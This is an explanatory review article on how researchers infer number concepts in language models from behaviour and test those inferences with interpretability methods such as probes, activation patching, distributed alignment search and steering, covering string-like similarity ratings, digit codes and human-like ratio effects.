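# Number concepts attributed to language models from their behaviour, checked against internal evidence

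## Inferring number concepts from behaviour, and the internal evidence that can test it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of it. Present-day models can add numbers and put them in order, though nobody programs them to do so. Researchers often describe these abilities in terms borrowed from the study of human number sense, saying that a model has a "number line" or "knows" that 37 is more than 34. In doing so, they attribute to the model a *number concept*, which here means whatever in a model lets it treat numerals as standing for quantities, with order, size and arithmetic relations.

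Many descriptions of number concepts in language models rest on behaviour. A researcher writes prompts, collects the answers and infers what must have produced them. The conclusion is a *behavioural attribution*, a claim about what a model represents or computes that is drawn only from its inputs and outputs. Researchers can check such claims in a way that psychologists rarely can with people, because anyone with access to the network can measure and alter every value inside it. The field that does this is called mechanistic interpretability.

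The claim that a model understands which of two numbers is larger combines three claims: the model answers correctly, some state inside it varies with the quantities that the numerals stand for, and that state produces the answers. A behavioural test shows only the answers. A model could answer correctly without any state that tracks quantity, or it could have such a state and answer without using it.

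### Rival procedures for one task

Suppose a model always picks the larger of two two-digit numbers, but is tested only on pairs whose first digits differ. The numbers from 10 to 99 form 4,005 pairs, and 3,600 of them meet this condition. The model could have memorised those 3,600 answers, it could compare only the first digits, or it could work out two magnitudes and compare those. All three procedures give the same answers on these pairs, so we can't tell from a perfect score which one the model uses.

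*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers, using 2,000 ordered pairs with different first digits. The choice of pairs makes sense because Qwen writes a number one digit at a time, so a change of answer shows up in the first digit it writes only if the two numbers' first digits differ. But correct answers on those pairs also fit a rule that compares only first digits, so the study's conclusions depend entirely on its internal experiments.

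*Matched prompts* work better. They differ in only one respect, so a researcher can attribute a change in the answer to that difference. For example, if 37 and 24 are changed to 37 and 34, the first digits no longer determine the answer. The table below shows the answers that six procedures would give, with 9 and 10 as a further test.

| Procedure | 37 and 24 | 37 and 34 | 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
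| Table of two-digit pairs with different first digits | 37 | no entry | no entry |
| Table of all two-digit pairs | 37 | 37 | no entry |
| Compare first digits only | 37 | tie | 9 (wrong) |
| Compare first digits, then second digits on a tie | 37 | 37 | 9 (wrong) |
| Compare lengths, then digits from the left | 37 | 37 | 10 |
| Compare magnitudes | 37 | 37 | 10 |

Matching pairs is difficult because changing a digit can also change the gap between the numbers. Replacing 24 with 34 in a comparison with 37 alters one digit but shrinks the gap from 13 to 3, and a model that represents magnitude only roughly would make more errors there too. A pair with the same gap of 3 but different first digits, such as 41 and 38, would help. In every such pair, though, the smaller number has the larger second digit, which might also mislead a model.

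Psychologists have met the same difficulty with people. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* describes experiments by Nuerk, Weger and Willmes, who compared pairs like 42 and 57 with pairs like 47 and 62, which have the same gap of 15. People are faster and more accurate on 42 and 57, where the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. This is evidence against the idea that people always place each number as a whole on a single mental line. *Congruency and distance effects vary across simultaneous and sequential two-digit integer, fraction* lists two explanations that remain possible. People may mostly process the digits separately, or they may also have access to the whole magnitude and differ in how efficiently they use each strategy.

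Testing more prompts rules out some rival explanations but never all of them, because a long enough lookup table can reproduce the answers to any finite list of prompts. The explanations in the last two rows of the table above are even harder to rule out. Comparing lengths and then digits is a correct method for all whole numbers in ordinary decimal notation, so no answer to such a question could distinguish it from a comparison of magnitudes. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) draws on the vision scientist David Marr to make the general point that many different algorithms can produce the same behaviour.

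In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. There are only 3,481 possible questions, and many of the networks reached perfect accuracy. According to the study, they did so in different ways. "Clock" networks place each number on a circle and add the two angles. "Pizza" networks average the two points and find which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. Both kinds choose the same answers, but the Pizza score for the correct answer carries an extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle between neighbours on the circle. This factor lowers the score when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. Output scores can therefore distinguish procedures that have the same accuracy.

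However, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analyses hundreds of such circuits and concludes that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. The two research groups disagree even though the networks are tiny and every weight can be inspected, which shows that internal evidence also needs interpretation.

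### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, the units of its vocabulary, and model families split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a token for each number of up to three digits. Qwen therefore receives 37 as a 3 followed by a 7, so its input shows the first digit directly. Llama receives 37 as one token and must have learned from its training text that this token begins with a 3. The number of tokens also differs between models. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports two tokens for 99 and three for 100 in Gemma and Qwen, but one for each in Llama 3.

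How much this matters depends on the task. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found the same qualitative patterns in Qwen3, which mostly splits numbers digit by digit, and Olmo3, which mainly groups digits in threes.

Each token then becomes a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running total is the *residual stream*. Its value at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*, which in Qwen2.5-7B consists of 3,584 numbers. A hidden state is a point in 3,584-dimensional space, and a "direction" is a straight line through that space.

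Each layer has *attention heads* and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight, then adds a transformed mixture of the information at those positions to the current one. A model needs attention to compare 37 with 34, since the two numbers start out at different positions. The MLP works on one position at a time and contains thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron responds non-linearly to certain combinations of values in the hidden state, and adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to its response.

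After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. *Readout* is any later processing that turns an internal representation into an answer. A *circuit* is a set of heads, neurons or other components that researchers have shown to carry out a task or part of one.

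### Probes

The simplest way to look for quantity inside a model is to train a *probe*, a much smaller model that takes hidden states as input and predicts a property such as the value of a numeral. A linear probe computes only w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state h plus a constant. If it predicts the values of numerals that were absent from its training data, the hidden states contain information about value that a simple formula can recover.

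A probe's high accuracy may overstate what the model represents, because the probe can learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*. In labelling parts of speech, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer had almost the same accuracy, 97.2 and 97.3 per cent. On the control task they scored 71.2 and 92.8 per cent, so the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 and the other's only 4.5.

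*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained linear probes on the embeddings of number tokens to predict remainders. In the older model GPT-2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 99.9 for the remainder after division by 10 and 99.4 for division by 2, but did no better than chance for 3, 7 and 9. These failures can serve as a control for the successes, because a probe that could memorise any labelling would have predicted those remainders too.

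A good control has to rule out the particular shortcut that the task offers. For two-digit numbers, the obvious shortcut is again the first digit, which alone accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variance in value among the numbers 10 to 99. A probe that recovered only the first digit would look like a near-perfect magnitude detector. Scoring the probe within decades, for example on whether it puts 34 below 37, rules out this shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same logic to a different problem, where the shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning. Its control probes had to learn from labels shuffled among states at the same position.

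Even with such controls, probes find only correlations, and a model may carry information that it never uses. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses, and then test those hypotheses by intervening on the network.

### Distances between hidden states

Similarity analysis needs no trained probe. A researcher collects the hidden states for a set of numbers, measures the distance between each pair, and compares the pattern of distances, called the *representational geometry*, with the predictions of different hypotheses. If the model uses an evenly spaced number line, 37 should be as far from 34 as from 40. If it treats numerals as strings of characters, 37 should be closer to 34, because they share a digit. If it uses a compressed line, on which larger numbers are closer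 together, 37 should be slightly closer to 40.

This is good for comparing hypotheses about the overall layout but poor at showing how the model uses it. An ordinary distance counts every dimension of the hidden state equally, while a later layer may respond to just one of them, so the most striking shape in a plot may play no part in the computation. Hindupur and colleagues found both visibly curved number geometry in Qwen and a single straight direction on which the comparison largely relied. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B that the model did not use where it did the addition.

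### Patching and learned subspaces

*Activation patching* directly tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher runs the model on an original prompt and a counterfactual one, copies part of a hidden state from the counterfactual run into the original run, and lets the model finish. If the answer changes, the copied part affected it.

The crudest form of patching copies a whole hidden state. If a prompt asks for the larger of 24 and 31, replacing the state for 24 with the state for 57 may well switch the answer from the second number to the first. But the patch changes the magnitude, the first digit and the identity of the numeral all at once, so it shows where relevant information is located but reveals little about what that information is.

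To be more specific, researchers patch a *subspace*, a small set of directions within the hidden state:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the hidden state from the original prompt and h_c the one from the counterfactual prompt, each a column of d numbers. R is a matrix with d rows and k columns, and its columns are the k directions of the subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Rᵀ is R with rows and columns exchanged, so Rᵀh_o and Rᵀh_c are the k coordinates of the two states along those directions. The bracket is the difference between these coordinates, and multiplying it by R gives a column of d numbers. The new state h therefore matches h_c inside the subspace and h_o in every direction perpendicular to it. With h_o = (2, 5), h_c = (7, 1) and the first axis as the only direction, h is (7, 5). If k equals d, h is equal to h_c.

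Choosing R is the hard part. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to do this. The researcher writes down a hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, for instance "store the magnitude of the first number, then compare". The algorithm predicts what the answer should be if one variable took its value from another prompt. DAS freezes the model and adjusts R by gradient descent so that patches produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of patches on fresh prompts that give the predicted answer.

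Geiger and colleagues use a toy network to show why a search is needed. The network computes "P and Q" correctly for all four combinations of inputs. If its first hidden unit stored only P, then on a run where P is false and Q is true, patching in that unit's value from a run where both are true should change the answer to true. The answer stays false because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of P and Q. Once the researcher rotates the hidden state back, every patch works, which shows that the network does implement the algorithm, but spread across its units.

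For number comparison, IIA can separate two hypotheses only if the test prompts include patches for which they predict different answers. When the first number's magnitude is patched from a prompt with 57 and 12 into one with 24 and 31, a magnitude hypothesis and a first-digit hypothesis both predict that the answer will switch to the first number. When it is patched from a prompt with 37 and 52 into one with 34 and 36, the magnitude hypothesis predicts a switch because 37 exceeds 36, but the first-digit hypothesis predicts no change because the first digit is still 3.

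A high IIA can also be too easy to get. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. How much this shows depends on how freely the search may redescribe the hidden state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted non-linear map can align any network with any algorithm. It also reported 100 per cent IIA on a language task with randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. The formula above allows only linear subspaces, and the score is meaningful because of that restriction.

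Linear searches can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction that combines two components: one that varies with the input but has no path to the output, and one that has such a path but is normally dormant. Patching along this direction activates the dormant path, so the output changes as it would if the researcher had found the real mechanism. A simple check is to remove the disconnected component and see whether the effect remains. Wu and colleagues dispute how this diagnosis applies to DAS.

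Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat this as part of a wider problem, which is that patched states are often unlike anything the model produces by itself. For example, if all natural states lie within a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate hidden pathways. This is a practical concern for number representations because they often lie on curves and circles.

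The most recent warning comes from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), which found that patching a subspace learned by DAS often moves the output further than patching the whole hidden state that contains it. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. The effects of a part and the remainder roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the other way. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of the real input, most of the excess disappeared. Patching the whole state is a sensible baseline because it involves no learning. IIA can hide the problem because a patch counts as a success once the answer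 flips, however far it overshoots.

Researchers also use patching to find circuits, by testing which components matter to a task. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that a circuit can closely match a model's average performance but poorly match its behaviour on individual prompts, which makes it harder to use circuits to explain particular mistakes.

### Steering

In *steering*, which needs no second prompt, the researcher moves the hidden state along a chosen direction or path and observes the output. The simplest version replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. If moving further along a supposed magnitude direction makes the model treat 34 as a larger and larger number, until it judges 34 to be greater than 37, the direction influences the answer.

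Feucht and colleagues steered Llama's arithmetic along directions they had found with probes, and the probes worked on tasks they had not been trained on, which is impressive. The weakness is that they had to scale the features up by a factor of 10, which can take the model's state well outside its natural range. They also suggest that these features alone may not fully override later processing. Steering shows that a direction can change an answer, but patching is needed to test whether the model relies on that direction at ordinary strength.

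### Three questions and four verdicts

For each attribution in the cases that follow, we ask whether the hidden states contain the relevant information, whether the output depends on that information, and whether it explains the pattern of successes and errors.

They stay close to the criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, for saying that part of a model represents a property. Harding requires information, use, and the possibility of misrepresentation, though *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last as a criterion. Harding includes misrepresentation because an explanation of a model should cover its failures as well as its successes. Suppose a model answers that 34 is larger than 37. If its internal value for 34 is above its value for 37, the model has misrepresented a quantity,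 and the representation explains the mistake. If the two values are in the right order, the fault lies in the readout, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model has no grasp of magnitude.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. Internal evidence *confirms* an attribution when it agrees with it. For example, if the attribution is that the model compares magnitudes, the evidence confirms it when patching a magnitude subspace changes the answers as predicted, including on pairs like 37 and 34. It *refines* the attribution when it corrects the content, for example by showing that the model uses magnitude only to within a decade and settles closer cases by the second digit. It *undercuts* the attribution when it counts against it, as it would if only the first digit affected the answers. The attribution is *untested* when no adequate test exists, including when a probe has found the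 information but nobody has checked whether the model uses it.

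## Similarity ratings that treat numbers partly as strings of digits

The digits 911 can stand for a quantity or an emergency phone number, and language models are trained on text that contains both uses. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) examined how models handle this double role by having six of them rate the similarity of pairs of numbers. They inferred from the ratings that the models blend two notions of number, one as a quantity and the other as a string of characters.

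The method comes from psychology, where researchers use similarity ratings to work out how people represent things like colours. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it works just as easily on language models, whose ratings reproduce the colour wheel. It needs no access to a model's internals, so Marjieh and colleagues could include closed models. Inferring representations from ratings is risky, though. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's similarity judgements break the rules any distance must obey, including symmetry. Marjieh and colleagues averaged the ratings for the two orders of each pair, which erased any asymmetry before the analysis.

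### Numerical distance and edit distance

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each rated every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar), which took a million prompts per model. Marjieh and colleagues then tested how well two theoretical distances predicted the ratings. The numerical one is

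d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log(x + ε) − log(y + ε)|)

where ε is 0.0001 and is there only because 0 has no logarithm. For 100 and 200, the logarithms differ by log 2, or about 0.693. Since exp(−0.693) is 0.5, the distance is 0.5. If we ignore ε, the formula is just 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Researchers dispute whether language models really space numbers logarithmically, but this formula fitted the ratings better than the plain difference |x − y|.

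The string-like distance is the *Levenshtein* or *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Write a′ for the string a without its first character. Then:

- if one string is empty, lev(a, b) is the length of the other;
- if a and b start with the same character, lev(a, b) = lev(a′, b′);
- otherwise, lev(a, b) = 1 + the smallest of lev(a′, b), lev(a, b′) and lev(a′, b′).

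The strings "100" and "200" start with different characters, so the third rule applies. Its three options are 1, 1 and 0. The last is 0 because removing the first character from each string leaves "00". The rule adds 1 to the smallest option, so the edit distance is 1.

Marjieh and colleagues turned each distance into a similarity by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. The largest edit distance in this range is 3, so 100 and 200, which differ in one digit, have a string similarity of 0.67. Their numerical similarity is 0.5. In contrast, 199 and 200 have a numerical similarity of 0.995 but a string similarity of 0, because they share no digits. The researchers then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the two similarities that best matched each model's ratings.

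### How the ratings divide

The table gives the average R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a predictor accounts for. Besides the default prompt, Marjieh and colleagues used versions that wrapped each number in int() or str(), the Python functions that turn a value into an integer or a string. The last column is the combined R² minus the numerical R².

| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical alone | Edit distance alone | Gain from adding edit distance |
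|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | .726 | .608 | .214 | .118 |
| int() | .722 | .646 | .157 | .076 |
| str() | .621 | .411 | .310 | .210 |

The last column is the best measure of string-likeness because the two distances are correlated (.266 among the numbers below 500), so edit distance alone would partly predict even purely numerical ratings. By this measure, the string-like part of the ratings is real but fairly small. It shrinks by about a third under int() and nearly doubles under str().

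Numerical distance still explains more of the ratings than edit distance under str(), but the prompt partly encourages this by asking how similar "the two numbers" are and labelling each string "Number:". When Marjieh and colleagues replaced "similar" with "close" for GPT-4o, its ratings depended more on numerical distance, though shared digits still clearly affected them.

They also asked GPT-4o and the two Llama models about numbers in base 4 and base 8, reasoning that a habit of comparing strings should persist in an unfamiliar notation. In base 4, for example, 64 and 128 become 1000 and 2000, which are one edit apart. For Llama-3.1-70B, the R² of numerical distance alone fell from .78 in base 10 to .34 in base 4, while that of edit distance alone rose from .11 to .37. For GPT-4o, the R² of numerical distance fell from .43 to .30 and that of edit distance rose from .36 to .43. These results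 fit the claim that the models treat numbers partly as strings of digits, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a model that can't work out what 3020 means in base 4 has little except the digits to go on.

A more basic problem with reading these ratings as evidence of a blended representation is that the question doesn't specify in what respect the numbers should be similar. Rating 100 and 200 as similar is therefore not a mistake. A model could store quantity and spelling separately and combine them only when it produces a rating, because the vague question makes both relevant.

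### Choosing a test tube

To find out whether string-likeness causes mistakes, Marjieh and colleagues wrote a task with a right answer. A model needs a compound at about 785 parts per million and must choose the test tube with the most similar concentration, from one at 685 and one at 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares two digits with the target. In every three-digit item, the string-like option was 100 below the target, while the other option kept the target's first digit and so was always closer. These are the lowest error rate and the two highest, averaged over both orders of presentation:

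| Model | Errors, three digits | Errors, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

Marjieh and colleagues treat these errors as a measure of string bias. But each item has only two options, so any wrong answer counts as string-like, even if it was a guess. Llama-3.1-8B's 47 per cent on five-digit numbers is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model may be unable to tell which number is closer. Some items are also hard for any system with only a rough sense of magnitude. For example, the rules for building items allow a target of 399 with options of 299 and 314, which are 100 and 85 away.

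Replacing 685 with 694 would give a matched item, since 694 is about as far from 785 (91 rather than 100) but shares no digits with it. If the model then made far fewer errors, that would mean the shared digits caused the original errors.

The ratings are also a poor guide to which model makes the errors. Edit distance alone accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's base-10 ratings and only 11 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B's, yet GPT-4o made almost no errors and Llama made many. This compares only two models, and GPT-4o may just be better at arithmetic. Still, whatever makes GPT-4o rate numbers partly as strings doesn't stop it from comparing quantities when the question clearly requires it.

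### Probes in Llama-3.1-8B

Marjieh and colleagues looked inside one of the six models, Llama-3.1-8B. They took hidden states from the last token of the default prompt, just before the model gives its rating, and trained two linear probes on 9,500 random pairs of numbers. One learned to predict the numerical distance between the two numbers and the other the edit distance. After comparing all 32 layers they chose layer 25, then tested the probes on 250,000 pairs from the lower half of the range. The correlations were:

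| | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Integer probe | .917 | .393 |
| String probe | .527 | .650 |

So the hidden state contains information about both distances, but it encodes the numerical one far more precisely. Each probe had only about 4,100 adjustable values and could not have memorised the test pairs. However, each number appeared in about 19 training pairs on average, so the test used new combinations of numbers from the training pairs.

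Marjieh and colleagues take the other two correlations, .393 and .527, as a sign that the two notions are entangled inside the model. Much of this overlap would appear even if the model kept them apart, because a probe that can't recover edit distance well will use whatever correlates with it, including numerical distance. Suppose the hidden state held numerical distance perfectly. The errors of a least-squares probe are uncorrelated with anything it could have recovered, so a probe scoring .650 on edit distance would correlate with numerical distance at .266/.650, or .41. The same calculation for the integer probe gives .29. The measured values are higher, but not by much.

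The bigger limitation is that Marjieh and colleagues trained the probes to predict the theoretical distances rather than Llama's own ratings, so the results don't connect the information the probes found to the model's answers. They also didn't alter any hidden state to see whether the ratings would change. The internal evidence confirms that one model has both kinds of information available when it answers, but not that it blends the two to produce its ratings, which remains untested.

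The shift between int() and str() is untested too, because the probes covered only the default prompt. Writing str() might change how the model represents the number, or it might keep both kinds of information and change which one the readout uses. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could patch the hidden states at the two numbers from an int() prompt into a str() prompt and see whether the rating becomes more numerical. Marjieh and colleagues left steering between the two types to future work, and no later study appears to have tried it.

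*The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) comes closest. It compares the hidden states for a number in sentences about quantity, order, comparison and properties such as being even, but it covers only the numbers 1 to 9. Any two different digits are exactly one edit apart, so edit distance can't explain any differences among them.

*Embedding models* turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search, so researchers can compare the vectors for different numbers without asking a model the vague question. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) did this and found that similarity followed edit distance more closely than numerical closeness. One of the clearest cases was Google's embeddinggemma-300m, which is based on a language model. The vectors themselves can therefore be string-like, even without a prompt that encourages it. However, developers train embedding models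 to compare texts, so their vectors may be more string-like than the hidden states of a chat model.

### A separate code for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025) reached a related conclusion from arithmetic mistakes in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. Levy and Geva argue that a model that added quantities and then wrote out the total would mostly miss by small amounts. GPT-4o made similar errors once the sums had 15 numbers.

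Comparisons gave similar evidence. Llama picked the larger of two numbers 94 per cent of the time when they differed only in the units digit, 97 per cent when they differed in the tens and 92 per cent when they differed in the hundreds. A model relying on a rough sense of magnitude should have been most accurate when the hundreds differed.

Levy and Geva therefore looked for each digit separately, with a *circular probe*. It converts the hidden state into two numbers and learns to match them to the point

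(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

where t is the digit. This puts the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and the angle of the probe's output gives its prediction. On 200 numbers left out of training, the probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. Mistral receives numbers digit by digit, but Llama doesn't, so its digit code can't just be a copy of its input.

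The choice of base serves as a control. Probes for base-5 digits scored 67 and 72 per cent, and no other small base exceeded 16 per cent. A probe that placed whole numbers on a single circle of 2,000 positions scored under 1 per cent, which Levy and Geva take as evidence against a code for value. This test is harsh because neighbouring numbers on the circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. The model could still encode approximate magnitude, as the integer probe's .917 suggests. But the digit code might also supply that magnitude, because a number's first digit and length determine its rough size.

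Unlike Marjieh and colleagues, Levy and Geva also intervened on the model's internal states. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped the state for 375 to the opposite side of the tens circle, which should turn the 7 into a 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10 per cent of the time for the tens digit and 15 per cent for the hundreds and the units. About half of the answers were close to it. A comparable intervention on a linear value code succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, so the digit code does affect the output. But the success rate is still low, and Levy and Geva had to amplify the flipped part 19-fold, the most they could use while the model still answered with a number. They accept that the model may hold other representations of the same number.

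*Beyond the Readout* (2026) has stronger evidence that a model represents more than the digit it is about to write. It used distributed alignment search to find a subspace for the number in the answer, then split it into a part that drives the current digit and a part with no direct effect on that digit. Changing only the second part left the probability of the current digit at about .96 but redirected the later digits.

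Later studies of errors weaken Levy and Geva's evidence for separate digits. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes recent work in which addition errors cluster around carries, as they would if a model computed each digit as a continuous quantity and then rounded it. Suppose the correct total is 397 and the model computes the hundreds digit as 3.97. A little noise could make it write a 4 and answer 497. That error is an exact multiple of 100, like the ones Levy and Geva found, but it comes from a noisy continuous quantity.

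The circle also fails to match some of the evidence. It makes 9 and 0 neighbours, so noise should confuse them as easily as 4 and 5. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studied models that split numbers into single digits, found 0 and 9 far apart and errors that moved a digit by one step without wrapping around. Bolton and colleagues gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems, and in small Qwen models the errors in the low-order digits mostly kept the digit odd or even. Neighbours on a circle of ten are always one odd and one even digit, so that circle alone predicts errors that switch between the two. A model may also use circles with other periods, such as 2, known as Fourier features. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the same dominant periods in the number embeddings of models from different families.

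Errors can also arise after the model has worked out the right digit. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers, using a set of sums half of which it got wrong. Some of the probes assumed that digits are represented on a circle. In the late layers, one of these identified the first digit the model was about to write about 92 per cent of the time, and another identified the correct first digit more than 90 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues think the probes may be refining partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode fully, in which case much of the error would arise in the readout. A classifier that didn't assume a circle did just as well, so these results support the claim that the model encodes digits, but not that the code is circular.

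Levy and Geva's digit code, which stores hundreds, tens and units separately, refines Marjieh and colleagues' claim that models treat numbers partly as strings. In 81 per cent of the pairs from 0 to 999, both numbers have three digits, and their edit distance is almost always the number of places in which the digits differ. A model with this code could therefore rate 100 and 200 as similar without treating them as strings, since place value is part of what a numeral means. Numbers of different lengths can help distinguish the two explanations. Both 112 and 120 are one edit away from 12, and their numerical distances from it are nearly equal, at 0.89 and 0.90, but 112 shares its tens and units digits with 12, while 120 matches it in no place. If place value explains the ratings, models should rate 12 as more similar to 112 than to 120. The million ratings from each model already include these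 pairs.

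## Human-like distance and ratio effects and the compressed number line

People take longer to judge that 9 is larger than 8 than to judge that 9 is larger than 2. Psychologists often explain this with a mental number line on which nearby numbers are easy to confuse and large numbers sit closer together than small ones. Researchers have found similar patterns in language models and concluded that models have such a line too. This conclusion combines the claim that a model lays numbers out on a compressed line with the claim that this layout makes it worse at comparing numbers that are close in ratio. The internal evidence for the layout is fairly good, but the evidence that it impairs comparison is weak.

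### The three effects and Weber's law

*A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes the classic experiment, which Moyer and Landauer published in 1967. Stanford students picked the larger of two digits, and they were slower and slightly less accurate when the digits were close together, which is called the *distance effect*. People are also quicker with 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9, though both pairs differ by 1, which is called the *size effect*. The *ratio effect* covers both cases, since comparison gets harder as the ratio of the smaller number to the larger one rises. That ratio is 0.5 for 1 and 2 and 0.89 for 8 and 9.

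The ratio effect resembles Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference people can reliably detect is a fixed fraction of the quantity they start from:

ΔS/S = k

Here S is the quantity, ΔS is the smallest detectable difference, and k is the *Weber fraction*. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 60 dots from 50, but needs 600 to notice a difference from 500.

A logarithmic line would explain this, because it puts equal ratios at equal distances:

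log 60 − log 50 = log 600 − log 500 = log 1.2 ≈ 0.18

If the same amount of random noise blurs every position on the compressed line, the two pairs are equally hard. But they are also equally hard on an evenly spaced line if the noise grows in proportion to the number, so a ratio effect can't show which line produced it. Both explanations need the noise. Without it, even a heavily compressed line gives perfect comparisons, because log 9 is still larger than log 8.

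Inferring a compressed number line from distance and ratio effects is uncertain even for people. The Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* describes work by Krajcsi in which people comparing digits showed both a distance effect and a size effect, but the two didn't correlate. They should correlate if a single noisy number line produces both. Krajcsi suggests that they come from different mechanisms, and that the distance effect arises in a network of concepts where nearby digits have stronger links.

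### Ratio effects in language models

The earliest report, *Human Behavioral Benchmarking* (Shah and colleagues, 2023), measured how similar models' embeddings of different numbers were, instead of using the models' answers. It assumed that greater similarity corresponds to a slower human response, and on that assumption, models with different architectures showed all three effects. *The Representational Geometry of Number* also used similarity in place of response time, and found the size effect in Qwen2.5-Math on some tasks but not others. Both studies show that the geometry of a model's number representations could produce human-like behaviour if the model used it to compare numbers.

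Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tested GPT-3's answers in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*. GPT-3's confidence on direct comparisons was too high to show any effect, so they made the task slightly harder by assigning the numbers to x and y and asking whether x was less or greater than y. The model's confidence in the correct answer then rose with the distance between the numbers. It also rose when they added the word "hundred" to both numbers, which leaves the ratio unchanged, so ratio can't be the whole explanation. The distance effect was absent for letters of the alphabet and reversed for months.

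In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues later extended the idea to years. They found that larger models rate years as if the distances between them shrink logarithmically the further they are from a reference year.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich report the clearest ratio effect in the most recent paper, *Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026). They trained a model with 300 million parameters on synthetic sequences with no real text, then gave it 8,192 solved examples in its prompt and asked which of two three-digit numbers was larger. Accuracy fell from .97 when one number was half the other to .68 when the ratio was 14/15. When they asked whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third, accuracy fell in the same way, from .93 to .62. They compare these results with the number sense of people and young children, but they didn't examine how the model represents numbers.

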